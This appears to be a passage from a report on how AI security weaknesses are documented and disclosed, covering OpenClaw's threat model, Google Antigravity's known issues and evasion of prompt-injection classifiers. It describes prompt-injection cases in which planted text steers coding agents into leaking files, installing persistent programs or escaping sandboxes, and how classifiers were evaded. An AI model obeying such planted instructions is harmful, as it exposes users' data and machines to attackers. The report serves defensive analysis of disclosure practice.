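Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". An operator cannot tell from this whether the improvement is large enough to justify giving an agent a new permission. CloneGuard's general statement that it makes attacks harder has the same weakness. Its published bypass rate of roughly one in six is much more useful, even with a wide interval, because it is high enough to rule out using the detector as the only barrier in front of passwords or customer data. Outsiders can also check a rate, and CloneGuard's maintainers publish their evaluation data and scripts.

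A bypass rate should come with its test conditions. Promptfoo, which makes AI testing tools, lists three that determine what an attack success rate means: how many attempts the attacker had, which prompts the testers used, and who judged success. The rate also depends on the setting. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but in a graphical interface an attack usually succeeded eventually.

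A bypass rate of zero also needs careful interpretation. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, discussed a test in which some 6,000 attacks on an Opus 4.6 agent failed. He wrote that such a record gives no guarantee, and he still advised against deploying agents where an injection could do irreversible damage. If the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would be consistent with a true rate of up to about one success in 2,000, and a new kind of attack could succeed more often.

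A published bypass rate becomes outdated when the detector, the attacker or the setting changes. CloneGuard 0.6.0 dates from 9 April 2026, before Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were available to write attacks. The maintainers could keep the 16.7% rate useful by listing the software version, attacking model and test date with it, and by repeating the test whenever they change the classifier or a much stronger attacking model appears.

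## OpenClaw: a public threat model that rates the remaining risk

OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal agent that takes instructions through WhatsApp, Slack and other chat services. According to the project's trust page, which describes its security program, the agent can run commands on the owner's computer, read and write files, fetch web pages and send messages in the owner's name. Owners can also install skills, extensions that other people publish on the ClawHub marketplace.

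OpenClaw's maintainers publish a threat model, a list of the ways an attacker could harm the system and the defenses against each. Unlike Microsoft and CloneGuard, they rate the residual risk of every threat. The *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* listed 22 threats on 9 July 2026. The maintainers rated the residual risk critical for three, high for eight, medium for nine and low for two.

OpenClaw's threat model arranges the threats by ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by MITRE, an American non-profit research organization. ATLAS divides attacks into tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage (such as getting in or stealing data), and techniques, the methods for reaching those goals.

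Each technique has a number, so a security team can match OpenClaw's entries with those for other products. Some threats fit the scheme badly. For example, an attacker can flood the agent with messages to use up the owner's paid credits. The maintainers file this under the technique "Erode AI Model Integrity", although flooding leaves the model unchanged.

### The entry on exposed gateways

OpenClaw's gateway program receives messages, checks who sent them and passes them to the agent. If an owner makes the gateway reachable from the internet, strangers can find it. The maintainers describe this threat in seven fields.

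| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | T-RECON-001, the first threat under reconnaissance; it corresponds to the ATLAS technique "Active Scanning" |
| Description | An attacker scans for exposed gateways |
| Attack vector | Network scans, searches of internet address records, and Shodan, a search engine for connected devices |
| Affected components | The gateway and any exposed programming interfaces |
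| Current mitigations | By default the gateway accepts connections only from its own computer; owners can use Tailscale, a private network service, for remote access |
| Residual risk | Medium, because attackers can discover public gateways |
| Recommendations | Document secure deployment; limit how fast anyone can send discovery requests |

The medium rating looks low given what has happened to exposed gateways. MITRE (2026) investigated a case from 25 January in which a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces on the public internet. According to MITRE, the exposure let outsiders obtain credentials and run commands.

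The rating makes sense only because the entry is limited to the attacker's search for exposed gateways. The maintainers rate the theft of access tokens and unauthorized commands higher, in separate entries. The threat model organizes threats by stage of attack, so a single attack is split across several entries. An owner who has put a gateway online needs to read all of them, but the entry on exposed gateways doesn't link to the others.

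### Who sets the ratings

Under the contribution guide in OpenClaw's *docs*, contributors can suggest a severity, but the maintainers decide it during review. Jamieson O'Reilly, who founded the security firm Dvuln, leads the project's risk assessment. The guide defines a critical risk as full system compromise, or high likelihood combined with critical impact, and a high risk as likely significant damage, or medium likelihood combined with critical impact. These definitions don't mention mitigations, so they don't specify how much a defense should lower a rating.

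The threat model also has a risk matrix that combines likelihood and impact for 13 of the 22 threats. The maintainers have not applied it consistently, as four threats from the July copy show.

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Level in the matrix | Residual risk in the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A skill steals credentials | Medium | Critical | Critical | Critical |
| An attacker runs commands | Medium | Critical | High | Critical |
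| An attacker floods the agent with messages | High | Medium | High | High |
| A malicious skill evades ClawHub's checks | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The first two threats have the same likelihood and impact but different levels in the matrix, and so do the last two. Calling stolen credentials a full system compromise wouldn't justify rating them "critical" and running arbitrary commands lower, because running arbitrary commands fits that description at least as well. The matrix can't be showing the risk before mitigations either, because the residual risk for running commands is higher than its level in the matrix, and mitigations can't increase the risk.

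The entry on pairing codes, which admit a new sender or device, raises a similar doubt. In February the maintainers wrote that an attacker had 30 seconds to intercept a code. In July they wrote that the window was one hour for chat pairing, but they still rated the risk medium. Whether the software had changed or the first figure was wrong, the rating needed review.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model MAESTRO Framework Analysis* rates the exposure of model providers' access keys in configuration files as critical, while OpenClaw itself rates the theft of stored tokens, including those for providers, as high. These ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements, and they help an owner decide what to read first.

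### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In a direct injection, the attacker sends the agent instructions in a message rather than planting them in a web page or email. In February OpenClaw rated the residual risk of this attack as critical because the software detected suspicious patterns but did not block them.

The maintainers rated the remaining risk from indirect injection as high. OpenClaw puts fetched text between markers and adds a notice that the text is untrusted, but the model may ignore both. By July the markers contained a random element, which makes it harder for an attacker to forge the closing marker. The software also converted look-alike characters to their ordinary forms, but the ratings stayed the same.

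Direct injection may not deserve the higher rating. By default, an unknown sender has to complete a pairing step before the agent will respond, whereas anyone can publish a web page. The maintainers give both threats a high likelihood and separate them by impact, but a model that has accepted planted instructions can request the same tools however the instructions arrived.

By 10 September the maintainers had dropped both levels. OpenClaw's *Execution (AML.TA0005)* now rates each residual risk as "model-tier dependent". The entry on direct injection gives success rates of 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from a public contest the maintainers don't name. They add that adaptive attackers still succeed more than 80% of the time against the best defenses, and that smaller and older models are much easier to steer.

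The new text is more informative for an owner choosing a model. The low figures need care, though, because the contest counted an attack only if the agent both carried it out and concealed it. If an agent leaked a file and then told its owner, the attack would not have counted. In a different test, reported in Anthropic's system card, even single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded about nine times as often.

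The new wording also gives no overall risk level, so an owner can no longer rank prompt injection against other threats from the entry alone. For an owner who expects a determined attacker, the 80% figure is the right one to plan around, and "critical" is still a fair description of that risk. The risk matrix in OpenClaw's current index still rates direct injection critical, with top priority, and indirect injection high. The maintainers evidently revised the entries but not the matrix.

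### A recorded risk and a refused report

A separate file, SECURITY.md, sets the rules for reporting vulnerabilities. According to OpenClaw's copy from March, the maintainers do not accept reports of prompt injection alone, "without a policy/auth/sandbox boundary bypass", which means the attacker must also have got past a rule, a login check or the sandbox. The file also excludes public internet exposure, so the maintainers refuse reports about exposed gateways, which they record as a medium risk.

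Suppose a researcher submits a report showing that text on a web page can make the agent send a private file to an outside address. The maintainers would presumably close the report because the agent had permission to read the file and contact external sites, so the attack broke no rule. Yet their threat model lists this same sequence, planted text followed by data theft, as one of its three critical attack chains.

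The maintainers respond differently when a reported flaw crosses a boundary. In May they published an advisory about a flaw that let agents change gateway settings reserved for the operator. They rated its severity high because "the model/agent is not a trusted principal" in OpenClaw's design, according to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. They were also able to fix the flaw, and the gateway now rejects all but a few kinds of changes requested by agents.

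The best reason for the rule, which the advisory points to, is that if the maintainers already assume an attacker can steer the model, they learn little from another demonstration of it. The system's security then depends on the boundaries around the model, which are ordinary code that the maintainers can repair. The trust page also sets targets of seven days for fixing critical vulnerabilities and 30 days for high ones, which the maintainers could not meet for a weakness in a model that another company trained.

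The maintainers emphasize their workload. They have no budget for bug rewards, and in OpenClaw's *Security Policy* (2026) they complain about the volume of AI-generated scanner findings. Reporters must therefore demonstrate an impact and propose a fix, or their reports lose priority. *moe-reference*, a documentation package that reproduces a later copy of SECURITY.md, lists injection-only reports among those that people often file and the maintainers typically close without changing any code.

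Such exclusions are common. Google, for instance, pays no reward for certain known issues in its Antigravity coding tool. *Not a security issue* (2026), a post based on about 500 repositories with threat-model files, traces the most widely copied exclusion to Chrome. The Chrome team does not accept reports that assume the attacker is at the computer and can already run code as the user, because a browser cannot defend against the operating system.

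The comparison with Chrome is imperfect. Someone who can already run code on a computer has little to gain from attacking its browser, but a stranger who plants text on a web page starts with no access to the computer.

Critics can object that the rule hides how severe a threat is. A refused report produces no advisory or CVE entry, so a company that judges software by its advisories will miss a threat that the maintainers rate critical. The threat model partly makes up for this, since anyone can read the rating there.

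The rule does not help an owner who runs OpenClaw without a sandbox, which the maintainers describe as a deliberate operator choice. Without a sandbox, an attacker has fewer boundaries to cross, so fewer of the attacks that work count as vulnerabilities. The rule is a sensible way to manage a queue of repairs, but it makes the number of published advisories a poor measure of an installation's safety.

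### How the scope statement changed

The maintainers added the exclusion before they published the threat model, and for several months the two documents seemed to contradict each other.

| Date in 2026 | Threat model | SECURITY.md |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Not yet in the repository | Excludes all "prompt injection attacks" |
| 8 February | "Nothing is explicitly out of scope for this threat model" | No change to the exclusion |
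| March | No change to the scope statement | Excludes prompt injection only if it bypasses no boundary |
| 9 July | Sends readers to SECURITY.md for the exclusions | Still excludes injection that bypasses no boundary |

The commit (a recorded set of changes) that added the threat model on 8 February also edited SECURITY.md but left its exclusion of prompt injection in place. The maintainers may not have seen a conflict between the two documents, since the scope of a threat model is the dangers its authors analyze, and the scope of a reporting policy is the findings the maintainers will act on. But they did not explain the difference, and a researcher who had read only the threat model could reasonably have expected them to accept a report of prompt injection.

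The change to SECURITY.md had the greater practical effect. OpenClaw's copy of the file in release 2026.2.22 still excluded every prompt injection attack. Read literally, that wording let the maintainers refuse a report showing that planted text could break out of the sandbox. The narrower wording had replaced it by March.

The maintainers updated the threat model later. OpenClaw's documentation site still had the version dated 4 February on 25 May, so the new scope statement probably went online between 25 May and 9 July. The maintainers now call SECURITY.md the "current source of truth for vulnerability-report scope". The trust page still has the sentence "Nothing is out of scope", where it refers to the whole security program.

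### Adding a threat, and the promise of "known gaps"

Anyone can propose a threat by describing the scenario in a public issue in the project's trust repository. Contributors don't need to know ATLAS. According to OpenClaw's *Contributing Threat Model*, the maintainers look at a submission within 48 hours, check that the attack is feasible, assign an identifier and a risk level, and merge the entry. People can also suggest mitigations or show how several threats combine into one attack. The maintainers ask for specific proposals, such as a limit of ten messages a minute from each sender.

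The guide sends anyone with an exploitable vulnerability to the trust page instead. Microsoft does not make this distinction when it asks readers to report missing limitations. However, a researcher with a working injection that crosses no boundary cannot report it as a vulnerability, and the route for adding threats is public. The safest course is to describe the general class of attack in the issue and leave out the text of the injection.

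On the trust page, the maintainers promised that each risk in the threat model would include "known gaps", along with attack examples, current mitigations and recommendations for users. In the documentation they have kept this promise only in part. No entry has a field for known gaps. The phrase introduces a list in one place, the part on ClawHub's checks, where the maintainers concede three gaps:

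- New ways of disguising code can get past the pattern rules.
- Two of the scanners work only if the operator has enabled them.
- An installed skill runs with the agent's own privileges, because no sandbox separates the two.

The residual-risk field sometimes serves the same purpose elsewhere. "Tokens stored in plaintext on disk" shows an owner exactly what is missing, unlike "provider filters are imperfect." Most of the recommendations are development tasks, such as encrypting stored tokens, that an ordinary owner cannot carry out. The September entry on indirect injection is better in this respect because it advises owners to set tool permissions and sandboxing according to the damage they are willing to accept.

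The trust site may list more threats than the documentation. *Lecture 41*, an ai-hpc course page, counts 37 in the draft published there, 15 more.

The list of gaps in ClawHub's checks has improved since February. The first version recorded that the checks did not examine a skill's code, and it included the exact search patterns they used. Those patterns gave owners little they could act on and showed attackers which words to avoid. By July the maintainers had added code scanning, removed the patterns from the page, and lowered the residual risk rating for evading the checks from high to medium.

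## Google Antigravity: known issues that earn no bug reward

OpenClaw's maintainers have no money to reward people who report vulnerabilities, but Google's Vulnerability Rewards Program pays outside researchers who report new security flaws in its products. Google also keeps a public list of known issues in its AI code editor, Antigravity. The list warns readers about these weaknesses, and once one is listed, researchers can no longer earn a reward for reporting it.

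### The first week

On 18 November 2025, Google released Antigravity, a tool for writing software with an agent that can edit files, run commands on the computer and use a web browser. In the terms of use, Google acknowledged that the product "is known to have certain security limitations" and named data theft and unauthorized code execution among the risks, according to Dataconomy's *Antigravity runs out of credits so fast developers are quitting immediately* (2025).

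Researchers began sending Google reports on launch day, and Google then started listing the issues publicly, according to Johann Rehberger's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* (Embrace The Red). (An IDE is a code editor with other programming tools built in.) The list was online by 20 November, when Google linked to it in a reply to another researcher, Adam Swanda. Swanda's *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (AI Incident Database, 2025) describes how a web page could imitate the editor's privileged messages to the model. Google classed this as "Intended Behavior", and Swanda published the finding on 25 November.

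Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) describes a more serious report. Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems, found that instructions in a project folder could make the agent install a program that ran every time Antigravity started, even after the user removed and reinstalled the editor. Mindgard reported this on 19 November. Two days later Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" because it already knew about the issue. Mindgard objected that neither listed issue matched, and Google reopened the report the same day. On 25 November Google said it had passed the report to the product team, but that the flaw didn't seem severe enough for a reward.

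Also on 25 November, *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (Willison, 2025) described the listed issues as ineligible for rewards and as problems Google was working to fix. Rehberger reproduced a statement from Google to the same effect. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the replies to Swanda and Mindgard, because a company has no reason to fix behavior it intends. Google's analysts may have had no better label in their tracker for a weakness that was already on the list.

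### What the two entries contain

Mindgard copied both entries in late November. Each has a scope, a description and an impact.

The first known issue is data theft through indirect prompt injection. Google says text planted in source code or other material can steer the agent into leaking files from the user's computer. It adds that the agent is cautious with sensitive files but "there's no enforcement". The second is code execution under two of the three settings for terminal commands. Auto, the default, lets the agent decide which commands need approval, while Turbo lets it run everything except commands on a block list. Google asks researchers to "please file a report" if an attack works under the third setting, Off.

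A careful user can learn from Google's page that only the model's caution protects a file of passwords. The user can also work out that switching the setting to Off avoids the second issue as Google describes it, although the entry doesn't recommend this. Few users would have looked there, since the page's web address places it among "invalid reports" on Google's Bug Hunters site. Users did see a general warning about data theft when they first opened the editor, according to PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*. During the same set-up, Google recommended the Auto setting, under which the second issue applies.

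The entries have no dates, severity ratings, workarounds or individual status. Outsiders suggested some workarounds. Rehberger advised developers to approve commands by hand, disable dangerous external tools and consider other editors until Google had fixed the problems. Willison advised them to give agents only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits, to limit the damage a thief could do.

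The missing dates mattered within a week, when Google widened its entry on data theft. The original entry mentioned only leaks through Markdown, a formatting language that can make the editor load images from the web. On 25 November Mindgard noticed that Google had added "tool invocation" and "or by other means", without telling Mindgard. The new text was more accurate, since researchers had by then demonstrated several ways to steal data. But a researcher who had reported a leak through a tool on 22 November could not have shown from the undated page whether the exclusion already covered such leaks that day.

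### Later fixes and the state of the list

The code-execution entry was still in use four months after launch. *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026), a collection of bug reports dated 19 March, quotes Google asking for reports of attacks that work under the Off setting. It is unclear whether Google has since closed either issue. Analytics Insight's *Google’s Antigravity Faces Security Warnings Within 24 Hours of Launch* reported that Google had promised to post public updates as fixes rolled out.

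The Antigravity fix reported in April 2026 was for a separate flaw, though news coverage could easily suggest that Google had fixed these known issues. Azerbaijan's government computer-emergency team, for example, titled its notice *Google fixes critical prompt injection flaw in “Antigravity”*. The flaw was in the editor's file-search tool, which did not check its input properly. An attacker who had steered the agent could use the tool to run code even in the editor's strictest mode.

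According to *Prompt Injection Leads To RCE And Sandbox Escape In Antigravity*, by danusminimus, who found the flaw, Google received the report on 7 January, accepted it on 24 January and marked it fixed on 28 February. CyberScoop dates the report to 6 January and says Google paid a bounty. The flaw was in the implementation, and fixing it did not stop planted text from steering the agent.

### Work in progress or accepted risk

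Antigravity derives from Windsurf, another AI code editor, whose code Google licensed for about $2.4 billion. Rehberger says he reported related weaknesses to Windsurf in May 2025. He discussed them publicly in August, and in November he found many of them in Antigravity.

This doesn't prove that Google knowingly accepted the risk. Rehberger reported the weaknesses to Windsurf, and he guesses that the launch caught Google's security team off guard. But the weaknesses had been public for about three months, so Google had time to test for them and work on a fix before release.

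Google also put weaknesses it could fix under the same label as the model's susceptibility to attackers' instructions. Rehberger considered the fixes "relatively simple", which is plausible for some of his findings. For instance, Antigravity let the agent use external tools without asking the developer, and Google could add an approval step. Google could also address Swanda's finding by having the editor remove imitations of its privileged messages from web pages. Swanda's attack succeeded every time with the imitation and less often without it, so this change would help but wouldn't make the model immune. Google could therefore have been working honestly on the fixable weaknesses while accepting that attackers would go on steering the model.

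The available evidence suggests that, at least until March 2026, "known issue" in practice meant a risk Google had accepted. Google had called the behavior in such reports intended, and its code-execution entry still excluded the default setting after four months. Over the same winter, Google fixed the file-search flaw in only 52 days.

Google's handling of two later findings fits this reading. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) published both in July in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, written for the firm Pillar Security. In one, the agent writes a project settings file that the editor later executes automatically. ndevtk had also described this weakness. Google accepted both reports as valid but lowered their severity because it considered the attacks difficult. It patched neither, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking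 them*. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* lists a fix for each of its five other findings, most of which concern other companies' tools.

Google rated the severity lower partly because a victim must first trust a malicious project. That requirement offers little protection in Antigravity. Mindgard and ndevtk both found that the agent, the product's main feature, doesn't load until the user marks the project as trusted. An attacker still needs to get a developer to open the project, but developers often open strangers' code.

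### What AI vendors accept and refuse

Google is unusual in publishing such a list for one product, but many vendors refuse some kinds of AI-related report. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors from nine product categories compiled by Gartner, a market-research company. They searched bounty platforms, standard security files and the web for policies. They found no reporting channel at 96 vendors, and only 48 of the other 168 mentioned AI weaknesses.

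The researchers divided the relevant passages from those 48 into 422 units and sorted them by theme. To test the scheme, two of them independently coded the same 100 units and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then counted how often policies declared each type of weakness eligible or ineligible.

| Type of weakness | Mentions | Eligible | Share |
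|---|---|---|---|
| AI system: a broken security goal, such as unauthorized access to data | 32 | 29 | 91% |
| Model extraction: copying a model or its internal values | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking: getting a model to ignore its safety rules | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination: invented content | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The 91% is a share of mentions in policies, so it does not mean 91% of AI vendors accept such reports. Most of the 264 don't address AI weaknesses at all, and some of those may still accept reports of them under general rules. Cursor, a rival code editor, has fixed a prompt-injection flaw although its policy never mentions AI. The figures also cover what vendors promise rather than what they pay.

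Vendors gave several reasons for exclusion. Eight wanted evidence of real impact, seven regarded the result as expected behavior, five said it could not be reproduced reliably, and four considered the risk low. Only two said they could not patch the weakness. One was OpenAI, which said that such issues "cannot be fixed directly". Google gave a similar reason for refusing jailbreaks and added that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session.

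The lack of a fix can't explain the whole pattern. Model extraction also exploits how a model works, yet bug bounty policies almost always cover it, probably because it threatens the vendor's intellectual property, as Piao and colleagues suggest. Vendors seem to care more about who suffers the loss, and whether they can verify it, than about whether the cause lies in the model.

Google's Antigravity list is an exception to this pattern. Vendors usually accept reports of concrete harms like data theft and code execution, and here the victim is a user whose files an outsider can reach. Google nevertheless refuses to reward reports of either harm when a listed prompt injection causes it, even though Piao and colleagues count the company among the nine vendors that most actively encourage AI reports.

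### Duplicates, variants and the incentive to report

Excluding known issues from rewards is easiest to justify for plain duplicates. Rehberger and another researcher, p1njc70r, both reported that Antigravity could leak data through images, and Google gave them similar answers. Google would have learned nothing by paying for the same finding twice, and researchers will keep submitting such duplicates when the weakness is in the model itself.

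Each report also takes an analyst's time. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* says the company received over 140 reports on its generative AI products in the first year of its AI bounties, and about one in six led a product team to add a mitigation. The rate was similar across Google's whole reward program. Analysts still had to assess the rest, and a public list at least lets researchers check for issues Google won't pay for before they spend days on them.

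A new attack of a known class may depend on a separate flaw that Google can fix, as Swanda's did. Mindgard's attack worked with the terminal setting on Off, a case in which Google's known-issues entry invites reports, yet Google kept the report closed until Mindgard objected. Mindgard argues that its finding was not prompt injection, because the editor treats a project's rules as trusted instructions. That distinction is weak when a stranger wrote the project. The lasting backdoor is a better reason to treat the report as new.

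When a company excludes an issue from rewards, researchers may also publish an attack without first warning the company privately. PromptArmor skipped coordinated disclosure because Google had indicated that it already knew about the risk of data theft. Yet the published attack sent the stolen data out through Antigravity's browser agent, which Google had declared "out of scope for this known issues article". Literally, that phrase means that a leak through the browser agent is not one of the listed issues, but in a reward policy "out of scope" usually means that the company doesn't want the report. Willison, an experienced reader of such pages, described the listed attacks as ones that go through the browser agent. Google could have avoided the confusion by stating whether it wanted reports about that agent.

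Google has paid for other flaws in Antigravity. *RCE in Google Antigravity*, by sudi, reports a $10,000 reward for one that let an attacker run code. The file-search flaw is more like the second listed issue, because it also began with a prompt injection and ended in code execution. But it worked in a mode that was supposed to prevent this, and Google paid for it and fixed it.

The second entry still allows such rewards because Google limits it to particular settings. Since the 25 November edit, the first entry has covered leaks by the coding agent through Markdown "or by other means", so Google could treat almost any new route as already known. Google could restore the incentive by listing the known routes and paying for new ones that it can close. Describing the known routes in general terms would reveal little, since researchers had published several of them within a week of the launch.

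## Guardrail classifiers whose weaknesses are recorded by outsiders

Microsoft, Google and the maintainers of CloneGuard and OpenClaw write their own lists of weaknesses, but outsiders can also keep such records. In March 2025, Mindgard published *Meta Prompt Guard Guardrail Evasion*, *Protect AI Jailbreak and Prompt Injection Guardrail Evasion* and *Vijil Prompt Injection Guardrail Evasion*, which cover similar classifiers from three companies. Developers can download these classifiers from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and place them in front of a language model as guardrails. Mindgard reported that an attacker could evade them completely or make them much less accurate, so that attacks reached the application behind them.

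### How much notice the developers had

| Developer | Private report (2025) | Publication (2025) | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 11 March | 13 March | 2 |
| Protect AI | 12 March | 31 March | 19 |
| Vijil | 14 March | 28 March | 14 |

When a vendor can fix a flaw quickly, early publication exposes customers who would have been safe a few weeks later. Mindgard had little reason to expect a quick fix. A classifier's blind spots come from its training, so the developer has to retrain it, and the new version will have blind spots of its own. Two days is too short to retrain, test and release a model, and 19 days probably is too. A new release also doesn't protect operators who keep running the old copy.

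Advance notice is useful even when no patch is coming, because the developer can reproduce the finding, dispute any mistakes and write a warning for users. Two days gave Meta time to write a warning but hardly enough to check the finding properly. Mindgard does not explain why Protect AI got 17 more days than Meta, or record a reply from any of the three companies. If Meta agreed to early publication, there is little reason to object to the short interval.

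Mindgard's summaries are not very useful as warnings either. All three give the result in the same sentence, and its phrase "fully evade, or greatly degrade" covers very different outcomes. The summaries contain no miss rate, severity rating or version number. Mindgard also sells security testing, so it benefits from alarming findings. However, Meta itself concedes that attackers who study its classifier may get past it.

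### One finding in two databases

The finding later reached two public databases. One is AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, which belongs to an American non-profit. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar announced a rebuilt version with 277 new reports, some from Mindgard. AVID recorded the finding in *Meta Prompt Guard Guardrail Evasion* (2026, AVID-2026-R0433) and *Protect AI Jailbreak and Prompt Injection Guardrail Evasion* (2026, AVID-2026-R0431). The identifiers are dated 2026, so AVID evidently added the reports at least nine months after Mindgard's publication.

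The other database, Promptfoo's LM Security Database, summarizes research papers. One entry, *LLM Guardrail Evasion*, covers the classifiers from Meta, Protect AI and Vijil as well as products from Microsoft and Nvidia.

| Field | Mindgard on Meta | AVID on Meta | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected model | Meta Prompt Guard | Prompt Guard | Products from five companies, and probably similar ones |
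| Model version | None | None | Only for Protect AI (1 and 2) |
| Evidence | Short summary | The same summary, classed as "Advisory" | A research paper; independent reproduction "is not documented" |
| Severity | None | Impact: "(none)" | "Not rated by this catalog" |
| Mitigations | None | None | Five steps |
| Fix status | None | None | None |
| Maintainer's reply | None | None | None |

The version number in AVID's report, 0.3.3, presumably refers to AVID's own record format rather than the classifier, because the same number appears in AVID's *Nvidia NemoGuard Jailbreak Detect Guardrail Evasion* (2026). The report also has "(none)" under impact. According to AVID's *Auxiliary classes*, which documents the database's fields, the impact field holds taxonomy labels and scores for harm and severity. An empty field therefore means that nobody entered a score. Operators could misread it as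 a sign that the attack is harmless, a risk that Promptfoo's wording avoids.

The databases list different Protect AI models as having the weakness. AVID lists a "Prompt Injection Classifier" and a "Jailbreak Classifier", whereas Promptfoo lists two versions of the company's prompt-injection detector. Promptfoo is probably right, since Protect AI has published two such versions and tells users that the newer one does not detect jailbreaks. AVID's list may come from Mindgard's phrase "two Prompt Injection and Jailbreak classifiers", which could be read as one of each. Majumdar describes an automated tool that turns a web page into a draft report and could easily make this mistake, but AVID does not state how it produced this report.

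AVID's *Database* page ranks reports by how much quantitative evidence they contain. An "issue" is based on a handful of samples at most, and an "advisory" on a qualitative evaluation of several incidents. A "measurement" needs data and a metric, and a "detection" is a measurement that passes a critical threshold. Mindgard's finding entered the database as an advisory because Mindgard's summaries contained no evasion rate. Evasion is easy to express as a rate, as CloneGuard's maintainers did, and AVID has a field for such results.

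Promptfoo's caution about reproduction also applies to AVID. AVID copies Mindgard's summaries word for word and credits two Mindgard researchers, William Hackett and Lewis Birch. Someone who searches for Meta's classifier can find three records of one investigation and mistake them for three confirmations. The duplication is hard to notice because the databases use different identifiers and Promptfoo's entry does not name the researchers.

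Neither database shows whether the developer has done anything about the weakness. AVID is meant to include "mitigation techniques if any", but its documentation of the main fields lists no field for fix status or the developer's reply. This matters less for ordinary code flaws, which make up most of AVID's first 58 reports for 2026. Those reports repeat CVE entries, so an operator can use the CVE identifier to look for a fixed version. The reports on Meta and Protect AI have no CVE identifier, so an operator has to search the developer's pages for a newer model and guess whether it resists the attack.

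Promptfoo recommends mitigations, but most are work for whoever trains the classifier, such as adding more varied attacks to the training data. An operator can immediately follow the advice to combine the classifier with rule-based filters and other defenses.

Promptfoo's entry is also more useful to people who run a classifier that nobody has tested, because it warns that other guardrails with similar detection methods probably share the weakness. AVID used to record such general problems as vulnerabilities, which cover recurring failures, and single occurrences as reports. Majumdar explains that AVID has stopped adding vulnerabilities until specialists agree on what an AI vulnerability is. That is a good reason, but it leaves a weakness shared by several companies' classifiers scattered across separate reports. The two databases also mostly collect what is already public, unlike reporting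 schemes such as FLARE-AI.

### What the developers' own pages leave out

A model card is the page where a developer describes a model's purpose, test results and limits. It is the natural place for a downloadable classifier's known-limitations registry, because operators are likely to read it when they choose a model. None of the cards for these classifiers mentions Mindgard's finding.

Meta comes closest to recording such a weakness itself. In the model card for *Prompt-Guard-86M*, it warns that the classifier "is not immune to adaptive attacks" and that attackers can use the open model to construct inputs that mislead it. Meta still recommends deploying the classifier because less motivated attackers tend to use common techniques that are easy to detect, and because a successful attacker has to get past both the classifier and the language model behind it. These are fair reasons to use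 it as one layer among several. But Meta warns only that attackers might succeed, which is weaker than saying that researchers already have. It also reports reassuring test results on the same card. For example, the classifier caught 97.5% of jailbreaks from a dataset it had not seen in training, with false alarms on 3.9% of harmless prompts.

An operator who reads only this card will not learn of Mindgard's finding or of the replacement classifier, which Meta announces on its developer site in *Llama Prompt Guard 2*. The replacement's own card, Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, reports that on a new private benchmark, with false alarms held to 1%, the old classifier caught 21.2% of English-language attacks and the new one caught 97.5%. The old card gives a much higher figure for the old classifier, but it comes from different data and a different false-alarm rate, so the two results do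 not contradict each other. An operator who cannot tolerate many false alarms would still want to know the lower figure.

It is unclear whether the new classifier resists Mindgard's attacks. Meta changed how the classifier splits text into tokens, which should make some kinds of evasion harder. The model's license took effect on 5 April 2025, about three weeks after Mindgard's publication, so Meta had probably begun the work before Mindgard published. Both classifiers start from the same Microsoft language model, so some of the old weakness may have carried over. On the new model card, Meta invites vulnerability reports and keeps a general warning about attackers who adapt. Promptfoo also lists the new classifier among the affected systems in a separate entry based on the paper *When Benchmarks Lie*.

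Many systems still use the old classifier. Hugging Face counted 897,744 downloads in one month in mid-2026, about six times the number for the replacement. By September, its counter for the old model showed almost 4.5 million. These figures overstate the number of users, because automated systems can download the same model repeatedly. Meta released the replacement under a new name, so software that requests the old name still gets the old classifier. Meta last changed the old model's repository on 12 November 2025, eight months after Mindgard's publication. It could have added a sentence about the finding and a link to the replacement in that update.

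In the limitations section of its *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, Protect AI warns that the classifier handles only English, does not detect jailbreaks, and raises false alarms on system prompts, which are an operator's standing instructions to a model. It adds that the language and jailbreak gaps may limit the classifier against "advanced adversarial techniques", but does not disclose that anyone has evaded it with the kind of attack it is meant to detect. The card reports that the classifier caught 99.74% of injections in a test on 20,000 prompts from datasets not used in training. The card for the older version, Laiyer.ai's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection*, directs readers to the newer one, but Promptfoo lists both versions as affected.

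Vijil's card has no limitations section. It reports about 96% accuracy on the test portions of the two datasets that also supplied the training data. This accuracy reflects how well the classifier handles familiar material, but is very weak evidence of how it handles an attacker who adapts. The card for what appears to be Vijil's second version gives the same scores to the last decimal place, so the company may have copied them without testing the new model.

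Even a developer with a good registry can omit outsiders' findings about the products it recommends. In entry 1 of the Agent Governance Toolkit's limitations page, Microsoft suggests Azure AI Content Safety as an additional guardrail. According to AVID's *Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety Guardrail Evasion* (2026), the same Mindgard researchers evaded that service's hate speech filter or made it much less accurate. AVID dates the report to 4 March 2024. Filtering hate speech is a different task from detecting prompt injection, but Promptfoo also lists Microsoft's injection detector, Azure Prompt Shield, as affected. Operators should check both records before following Microsoft's advice.

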